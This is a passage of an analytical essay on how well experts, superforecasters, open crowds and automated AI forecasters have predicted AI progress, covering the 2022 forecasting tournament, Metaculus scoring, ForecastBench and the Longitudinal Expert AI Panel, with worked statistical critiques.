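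Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone agrees AI progress will be either fast or slow, that fast progress makes all four results certain and that slow progress rules them all out. The experts give fast progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters give it 10%, which are close to their averages in the table. The chance of all four results together is then also 25% for the experts and 10% for the superforecasters, whereas multiplying the separate percentages in the table would give 0.2% and 0.003%. The likelihood ratio is 25/10 = 2.5, and it would be the same with one benchmark or forty, because the first result already shows whether progress is fast or slow.

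Real beliefs are not this simple, and each result did add some evidence. For example, a forecaster could have expected good benchmark scores without expecting AI to write the full proofs that Olympiad problems require. Nobody asked the participants how likely they thought it was that all the results would occur together, so the true ratio can't be worked out, but it is probably much nearer to 2.5 than to 65. At 2.5, the person who began at 2 to 1 for the superforecasters ends at 1.25 to 1 for the experts. That is enough to remove a presumption in favour of superforecasters on AI, but not to establish one in favour of experts.

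### Experts were further off on climate technology

The experts' lead disappears over the full set of resolved questions, on which the Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts working within their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which is small and not statistically significant.

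Climate technology is one area where the experts did worse than the superforecasters, though both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000, or 60 times the actual amount.

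In all these cases the experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did. Their forecasts were more accurate for language models but less accurate for hydrogen and carbon capture. So the experts' lead on AI may come from a general expectation of rapid technological change, which happened to be right for AI, rather than from knowing more about AI. Six questions are far too few to tell which explanation is correct, but the possibility is a reason not to generalise from the AI results to specialists as a whole.

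Both groups comfortably beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That is about where the third percentile lies. However, individual participants did not beat two rules that need no expertise at all. One assumes that nothing will change, and the other extends the current trend. (The median of the participants' forecasts did better, and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend.)

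A question about the efficiency of training image classifiers illustrates the trend rule. The latest figure, from 2019, was a 44-fold improvement in seven years. Over four more years the same rate gives another factor of 44^(4/7), or about 8.7, so one team calculated a total of about 382 for 2024. Members of other teams objected that such growth is hard to sustain and usually falls back towards the average. A forecaster who takes that view has to judge when the trend will break, and across the resolved questions such judgements didn't make the typical participant more accurate.

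The institute attributes the rules' success to the choice of questions. Many were about rare events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, since scores rose by more than either group expected. Its good average came from the other subjects, and it would be a poor way to forecast anything that changes as fast as language models.

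### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The organisers wanted to know whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run views to trust. The groups' long-run views differed, with AI experts giving a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and superforecasters giving 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

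The institute sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates for each risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the worried and the unworried are equally likely to be right about 2100, because short-run questions can't distinguish between people who answer them the same way. Before the tournament's results came in, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected unclear results. He had compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and their median forecasts for the next few years hardly differed. He explained that an exponential curve and a flat line look much alike near the start.

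Long-run risk also depends on questions that even perfect forecasts of benchmarks such as MMLU would not answer. Participants argued about whether developers could make AI systems share human values, whether governments would regulate them in time, and whether people would hand over control of important systems.

A modest link between skill at forecasting AI and views on AI risk could also be missing from these data for statistical reasons. The score is based on a few dozen questions, some of which share a cause, so it is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. It also mixes subjects, so a participant who was right about language models and wrong about hydrogen could rank in the middle, even if only the language model forecasts bear on AI risk.

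The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will favor the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

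## Metaculus, open surveys and automated forecasters

Unlike participants in the 2022 tournament, users of forecasting platforms could revise their forecasts when ChatGPT came out. Metaculus, one such platform, has thousands of active forecasters and has published a study of more than 150 resolved questions about AI, so its record can be used to test what an open crowd knows about AI.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

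For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus publishes a Community Prediction, which is the median of users' forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Suppose ten people said 20% last year and four of them have since moved to 60%. The plain median is still 20%, but if, say, each recent forecast counted three times as much as an old one, the weighted median would be 60%. For a numerical question, each user submits a probability distribution, and the site averages these distributions.

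Metaculus has also computed a forecast called the Metaculus Prediction. It gives more weight to users with a good record and then extremises the result (moves it closer to 0% or 100%).

A prediction market's forecast is the price of its contract, so it needs no such formula. Traders who think the price is wrong can push it up by buying or down by selling. Their influence depends on how much money they stake, and traders who have been right before have more to stake. In the Community Prediction, by contrast, a newcomer's forecast counts as much as a veteran's made on the same day.

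Even this simple median is hard to beat. Metaculus reports that the Community Prediction has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. That record covers all subjects, so it provides little evidence of accuracy on AI questions in particular.

### Is 0.207 near chance?

Metaculus studied forecasts on every resolved question in its AI categories. There were 64 yes-or-no questions, with 10,497 forecasts by 2,052 users, and 88 numerical ones, with 13,683 forecasts by 1,114 users. The categories included funding, legislation and export bans as well as what AI systems could do. Lower scores are better in both columns of the table.

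| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

A critic described the Metaculus community's performance on yes-or-no questions as "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237 (lower is better). Metaculus replied that this figure came from a small subset of the questions and that the score for the full set is 0.207. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores 0.33 on average.

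Metaculus also pointed out that some questions are so uncertain that even a perfect forecaster scores badly on them. If an event has true probability p, the best possible forecast has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is above 0.207 whenever p is between about 30% and 70%. In a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, the community's score was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

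This reply defends the community's calibration but not its discrimination. Anna, who gave the same 40% to all 20 events in the earlier example, was also perfectly calibrated. It is better to compare the community with someone who, like her, knows only the base rate. About 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus's main feed resolve No. If the same was true of the 64 AI questions, someone who answered 30% to all of them would have scored 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, almost the same as the community. So the critic was wrong about the number, but may have been nearly right that the community knew little beyond the base rate. The Metaculus Prediction's 0.182 is a clearer improvement on 0.21, though 64 questions are too few to be sure.

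For the numerical questions, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). A probability distribution for a quantity implies an answer to every question of the form "will the value be at or below x?", and the CRPS is the average Brier score over all of them. With the question's range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where F(x) is the probability given to a value at or below x, y is the outcome, and 1[y ≤ x] is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise.

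The community's score of 0.096 is far better than the 0.172 from treating every value in the range as equally likely. When Metaculus resampled the questions to test for luck, the community did as badly as this baseline less than 0.1% of the time. But the baseline is easy to beat, because if the range is wide, it puts most of the probability on values that no informed person expects. A harder test would be to compare the community with a forecast that extends the current trend, which individual participants in the 2022 tournament failed to beat.

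The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the plain community forecast here. The community was overconfident on the numerical questions with the worst scores, and extremising increased that overconfidence.

### What a date on Metaculus means

Some of the best-known forecasts on Metaculus are dates that nobody can score yet, such as when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". A system that already existed inside a company wouldn't count until somebody had tested it and publicly announced it.

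A companion question about "weakly general" AI has narrower rules, which require a single system to pass a type of Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. A forecaster could expect AI to transform the economy within two years and still give a later date, because companies have little commercial reason to train their best systems on an old video game. The forecast date can therefore move later just because users come to doubt that anyone will run the tests.

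For the same reason, a Metaculus date isn't directly comparable to one from the AI Impacts surveys, whose questions cover every task. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most jobs, so an earlier Metaculus date doesn't necessarily mean that Metaculus users are more optimistic.

Precise rules make a question possible to score but move it away from what people wanted to know. They also fail fairly often. Metaculus had to annul 30 of 327 questions in a tournament in early 2026. Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets and Metaculus cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that their resolution criteria often cause trouble.

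### An open survey of people who follow AI

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, invited anyone to forecast what would happen in AI during 2025. Epoch AI later compared the 421 responses with the outcomes. Most respondents came through posts on X and the site's newsletter, and 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Four-fifths of those had five years of experience or less, leaving only about 60 people with more.

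AI Digest's respondents had chosen to follow AI closely, and were neither a sample of specialists nor a cross-section of forecasters. Three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. Half expected machines to be able to do every task by 2030, whereas the combined forecast in AI Impacts' December 2024 round was 2042. Some of that 12-year gap may come from how AI Impacts combines its answers, but much of it probably reflects who chose to respond to AI Digest.

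The survey's benchmarks test skills that are useful for AI research. RE-Bench covers open-ended machine learning problems, and a score of 1 is the level of human experts. The survey also includes benchmarks on software bugs (SWE-bench Verified), cybersecurity contests (Cybench), simple computer tasks (OSWorld) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath).

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
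|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI judged the median forecast mostly accurate, with Cybench as the one clear miss. But the OSWorld result stood at 66.3% at the time and was later corrected to 72.6%. With the corrected figure, two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, one was 7 points too high, and two were too low by 13 and 20 points. These forecasts were still much more accurate than those of either group in the 2022 tournament.

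The respondents had an easier task, though, because they were forecasting one year ahead and OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 275 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard answered after the o3 announcement. For them, 40% on FrontierMath was 16 points above the best existing score, rather than 38 points above it.

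The Cybench miss had a lot to do with how the question would resolve. Some respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny, so they were forecasting what companies would report as well as what models could do. The RE-Bench outcome also depended on who had run which test. It came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven problems, and other leading models might have scored higher if anyone had tested them.

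Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. These medians have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three questions are very weak evidence. Many respondents had doubted that models could give a novice much help in making a biological weapon, a mistake similar to the virologists'. Nobody could score the fourth forecast, on persuasion, because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

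The largest miss was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion by the end of 2025, compared with a median forecast of $16 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Revenue then grew almost fivefold. Epoch AI calculated that the two- to threefold growth many respondents assumed would have given at most $19.2 billion, even from the correct starting figure.

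By contrast, they overestimated the public's concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, up from about 0.4%, but only about 0.6% did. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it. If so, we should expect the same bias from specialists, who work even more closely with the subject.

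Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. There was likewise no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views in the 2022 tournament. The survey's 2026 round closed on 25 January 2026 and covered benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion.

### Automated forecasters catch up

The generalists in the surveys and tournaments so far were people. In 2026, AI systems built on language models became about as good as the best of them on ordinary forecasting questions. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability.

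The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark compares such systems with superforecasters. Its yes-or-no questions are either dataset questions, generated automatically from series such as share prices and conflict statistics, or market questions, taken from platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. An earlier institute post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated parity to November 2026, so AI progress again came slightly sooner than forecast, though well within the stated range.

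ForecastBench's index equals 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so perfect foresight scores 100 and forecasting 50% on every question scores 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people, so even superforecasters score closer to 50 than to 100.

"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, it would still trail them by at least the observed gap 41% of the time by chance. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These are too high to conclude that the systems are worse than the superforecasters, but they are not strong evidence that the systems are as good.

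A more serious problem is that the superforecasters and the latest systems have no questions in common. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024. It adjusts the scores for question difficulty, which requires estimating how well the superforecasters would have done on questions they never saw. The institute admits that these estimates become less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

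Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, also objects that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price on market questions, so a system could do well just by copying it. Of the forecasters with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they saw. None reliably beat it after a correction for the large number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity between those two on market questions may therefore mean only that both stayed close to the market price. This matters for specialist subjects because few narrow technical questions have a market price to copy.

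Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison, in which bots and a team of ten paid Pro Forecasters answer the same questions without seeing each other's forecasts. To avoid picking bots that were merely lucky on the shared questions, the organisers choose the ten-bot team by its results on other questions. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b / h)

where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and h is the probability the Pros gave to it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means that the Pros did better. The table combines results from Metaculus and Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Its last column converts each average score back into a typical ratio of b to h.

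| Season | Bot team's average score | Typical b / h |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

Neither of the 2026 gaps is statistically significant. The Pros had three days for each question in the spring and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had an hour and a half. Individually, the human forecasters kept a small lead, taking nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the first four.

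An AI system won the Metaculus Cup outright on 5 September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one man in Texas built the winning bot in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. But the Cup is open to anyone, so the people in it are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests, even though its author works with Preseen, a company that builds these systems.

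### A generalist forecast for a few dollars

A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an automated forecast and takes ten minutes. Until recently, organisers of a specialist survey who wanted to compare its results with generalists' forecasts had to recruit the generalists, such as the 22 superforecasters in the virology study. Now almost any survey could include automated forecasts for comparison, and repeat them whenever a new model comes out.

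Automated forecasts are less useful for comparison if they aren't independent of the other sources. Automated forecasters search the web, so they may find a specialist survey and use its answers. Human forecasters already use AI for research, and AI systems trade on prediction markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. When forecasts from a platform, a market and an automated forecaster agree, they may all be based on much the same information.

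The evidence for parity also comes mostly from questions that resolve within months. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic thinks people still forecast better than AI over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, for example to estimate how much a safeguard would reduce a risk. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

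Even a good conditional forecast may not answer the causal question behind it. In Alexander's example, a bad economy might help the Democrats win an election and then continue after it. A forecaster would be right to say that the economy is likely to be bad if they win, but that wouldn't mean their victory had caused it. An automated forecaster could try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too many to put to a panel of people.

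Such forecasts are hard to check in the real world because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one thing and continue the game from there many times. Success in a game might not carry over to real policy, but the researchers can observe the causal effect that a system has to forecast.

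The last exception is AI progress. Alexander says that both the best human forecasters and the best AI systems have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for instance, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open math problems, by the end of the year. He adds that some experts don't think AI questions pose a special problem. The misses may also share a cause, as in the 2022 tournament. Still, matching superforecasters is not very reassuring on AI progress, where their own record is poor.

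## The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. The institute asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public five or six questions about AI roughly once a month. It returns to the same people each time, whereas AI Impacts draws a new sample for each of its surveys, so the predicted dates in those surveys can shift just because different people answered. The institute also sets the rules for resolving each question before people answer, and pays prizes for accuracy.

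### Who joined

Murphy and colleagues looked for experts in four fields. They took names from citation rankings, top-rated papers at AI conferences, lists of contributors to leading models, and research institutions that work on AI policy. When too few people signed up, they widened the search.

| Field | People on the widened list | Took part | Share | Panel members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% | 76 |
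| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% | 68 |
| AI industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% | 76 |
| AI policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Total | 4,013 | 280 | 7.0% | 339 |

The last column groups people by current job. It also seems to include people whom other invitees recommended, which would explain the larger total.

The overall share of 7% is lower than the 10% response rate in the latest AI Impacts survey, and the industry list had the lowest share. Employees of the top AI companies made up 18% of the people invited but only 8% of those who answered the first wave. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to improve the world, made up 28% of respondents, compared with 14% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues count anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties.

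To correct for these gaps, they gave more weight to underrepresented kinds of respondent until the sample roughly matched the original lists. The medians barely moved, which suggests that imbalances in the traits they could observe had little effect on the results. But the weighting treats the few company employees who took part as representative of all those who declined, and the two groups may think differently.

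Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half that but spend twice as long on each survey, a median of 90 minutes. The panel has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, most of whom had taken part in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier research and been unusually diligent. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, which ended in June 2026 and is the latest with published results.

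### Are four fields narrow enough?

Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the four fields in the first three waves. They compared all six pairs of fields on 68 forecasts that could show faster or slower AI progress, which gave 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, which they describe as similar to chance.

Chance alone would produce about 20. The 32 found are little evidence either way on whether the fields differ, because the comparisons are far from independent. The same people answered every question in a wave, and many questions required three percentiles for each of several dates, so one accidental difference between economists and computer scientists could show up many times. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about once in a hundred tries, and the result would be evidence that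 the fields differ.

A comparison of groups this small can also easily miss a real difference. With about 70 people in each field, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of roughly half a standard deviation, and it will often miss anything smaller. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this lack of statistical power. Their data still count against the popular belief that economists are far more sceptical about AI than people who work at AI companies. Differences between individual experts account for about half of the total variation in forecasts, but their field seems to explain little of those differences.

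None of this tests whether specialists know more about their own topic, because the four fields are much too broad. The median expert predicted that autonomous vehicles will provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster predicted 8%. The experts predicted that AI-discovered drugs will make up 25% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while the superforecasters predicted 45%. A topic-specific survey would put the robotaxi question to people who run or regulate robotaxi fleets and the drug question to people who guide drugs through clinical trials. The panel has no separate group for either. It also counts a computer scientist who trains language models and one who studies computer vision as the same kind of expert, even on a question about coding benchmarks.

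The institute could learn more from its existing data by asking panelists whether they work on the subject of each question. The groups would be tiny for any one question, but three years of monthly surveys might provide enough responses for a useful comparison.

### Forecasts that have met outcomes

Some of the panel's forecasts can already be at least partly checked. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects several of the outcomes below. Todd joined the panel in August 2025, so he was assessing a group that included him.

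| Question | Median forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2030 | 75% (experts), 50% (public) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | 14% (experts) | At least 33% |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| US work assisted by generative AI, end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
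| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The experts underestimated how fast FrontierMath scores would rise. Their median forecast for 2030 was 75%, so a higher score that year would not in itself have shown a mistake, but AI systems passed 75% more than four years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more even by 2030. The best score was 29% when the first wave closed in August 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 40.7% at the end of the year.

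Todd's short-term forecast was 32%, which he says was higher than most. He gives its date as the end of 2026, but the questions in that wave were about the ends of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so he may have misremembered the date or read the figure off a curve. The forecast was too low for any of those years. More than six months before the panel answered, AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025, which was much closer.

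Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast AI scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, the score the median expert had forecast for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

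A reader's comment on that post makes the miss look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five problems. When the survey opened, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. Five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, a range that includes the experts' 14%.

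But the question was about the best score any model would reach, and with several strong models and a new problem set every quarter, one of them was likely to score well by luck. A forecaster who considered how the question would resolve should have forecast well above 14%. Todd reports that the best score reached 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15 and harder to attribute to luck.

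METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in the time a human expert would need, that the model completes 80% of the time. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the panel's eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, three days before the wave closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, at 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* points out that this was already within the range of the groups' median forecasts, with more than seven months of the year left. It exceeded the public's median and was 18 minutes short of the experts'.

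Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December is equivalent to a little over threefold a year. In the first wave, one panelist had put the growth of METR's horizons at four- to tenfold a year, and Murphy and colleagues thought the true rate was probably in that range. At those rates, 1.5 hours would grow to between 4 and 7.5 hours by the same date. The median panelist was therefore forecasting a slowdown, perhaps unintentionally. Todd forecast six hours, and in October he thought this was on track.

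METR's staff, who know the measure better than anyone on the panel, have forecast time horizons in an informal poll. The poll is the closest thing to a topic-specific survey on the subject, but its forecasts can't be compared directly with the panel's. The staff forecast the 50% horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, while the panel forecast the 80% horizon. The 50% horizon is always longer, and the ratio between the two varies from model to model because it depends on how steeply a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A fair test would ask the staff the panel's exact question.

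Murphy and colleagues told panelists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in November 2024, and most forecast about 4% for the end of 2025, a doubling. The source of the 2% figure later revised its estimate to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If Todd's 5.7% comes from the same series, use grew by only about 40%. In that case, the panelists overestimated growth, and their forecasts of the level were too low because their starting figure was too low.

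The results on the two benchmarks and METR's time horizon largely share a cause, as did the results on the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, so the three missed forecasts are closer to one independent miss than to three.

### Superforecasters change their minds

In the first three waves, superforecasters and experts gave statistically indistinguishable answers in 69% of the comparable forecasts. Where they differed, superforecasters expected less progress 86% of the time. By spring 2026, this pattern no longer held for some of the main questions. For example, the median superforecaster expected an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2028, while the median expert expected it in 2030.

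The eighth wave repeated a question from the first about how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. On the question's scale, 7 means a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 8 means one of the century such as electricity, and 9 means one of the millennium such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved in nine months, and changes in the panel's membership can't explain this because the same people answered in both waves.

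The superforecasters also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI, 2047 compared with the experts' 2050. Both dates assume that a majority of panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which each group gave an 80% chance. The question defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the cost. Both dates are later than 2042, when researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people, even though the panel's definition should be easier to meet. The panel's question mentions occupations, and questions about occupations also produced much later dates in the AI Impacts surveys.

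Participants in the fifth wave forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a question on which the superforecasters were themselves the specialists. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. AI was likely at parity with superforecasters in July 2026, but that may not settle the question, because the Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than a clear win for AI. Still, likely parity makes 2028 look like the best of the three answers, though quite possibly still too late.

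The superforecasters may have done better because they knew the subject, as their written reasons suggest that some of them knew the test well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that superforecasters were among those who most explicitly criticised the test's design. They objected to the lack of shared questions and to the many questions about weather, sport and financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement. One respondent noted that, with new systems tested every two weeks, one would eventually pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and has an interest in playing down the milestone, but these criticisms are good reasons to expect the milestone early.

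The virologists understood the laboratory work behind their question, whereas the superforecasters understood how an AI system would come to be scored as the winner. But superforecasters also gave the earlier date for METR's eight-hour horizon, a subject they have no special knowledge of. By 2026 they may simply have expected faster AI progress than the experts did, in which case we can learn little about specialists from their ForecastBench answer.

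### A share of votes reported as a probability

The first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. In the "slow" one, AI is a useful assistant whose abilities have improved little. In the first version of the institute's report, the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

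The question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for reality. It was a meta-prediction, so the answers were predicted shares of a future vote, not probabilities of either scenario. Someone who expects 30% of panelists to choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, however confident they are in that estimate.

To get from the expected share of votes, s, to the probability, q, that the rapid scenario really is the best match, we need two more numbers:

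s = q × a + (1 − q) × b

where a is the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" if it is the best match, and b is the share who will choose it anyway if it isn't. Nobody asked for a or b. If panelists will always judge correctly, a is 100%, b is 0% and q is 23%. If a is 70% and b is 20%, q is only 6%. If panelists are slow to admit that progress has been rapid, so that a is 50% and b is 5%, q is 40%. The same answer of 23% is consistent with all three.

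Readers pointed out the problem within two weeks of publication in November 2025. The institute reworded its findings to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction mattered because the report had used the 23% to contrast its experts with the heads of AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029. The median forecasts for benchmarks and adoption still support the view that the experts expected slower progress, but they don't show how likely the experts thought the rapid scenario was.

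The AGI question also relies on a future vote, but its answers are real probabilities. It asks for the chance that more than half of the panelists will agree, which is a yes-or-no event.

### Should we trust insiders?

In October 2026, Todd reviewed forecasts by four groups. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had done better but had still expected progress to be too slow. In his view, the heads of AI companies did best, though they were mostly a little too optimistic. A reader who expected what they promised within six months to take between six and 18 months would have done pretty well.

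The strongest case for listening to them comes from mathematics. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Problems and the result might come within a year or 18 months. In June the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which chose the problems, said AI was very far from saying anything serious about them.

The panel's second wave asked about them soon afterwards. Experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one by the end of 2027, and Todd himself gave 7%. Many panelists with high forecasts cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts ignored him or dismissed such announcements as corporate talk. One sceptic, a mathematician, wrote that AI could so far only produce new results that a top mathematician would find very easy. Respondents to AI Impacts' December 2024 survey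 had given a median date of about 2054 for a similar milestone.

An AI system seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, Hassabis's forecast was off by only a couple of months, though the system was OpenAI's, not his own company's. The mathematicians knew far more about why these problems are hard, but forecasting the date required a good idea of how fast AI was improving.

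Todd's wider ranking is weaker evidence. He chose which forecasts to compare after seeing the outcomes, and he derived the rule about six to 18 months from the same period it explains. Company leaders also make many predictions with no fixed way of settling them. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He named no test, so a grader could call that a near miss or a bad miss, or not count it at all. And in a period when almost everybody underestimated AI, whoever habitually predicts the fastest progress will rank highest, whether they do so because of inside knowledge or to attract investors.

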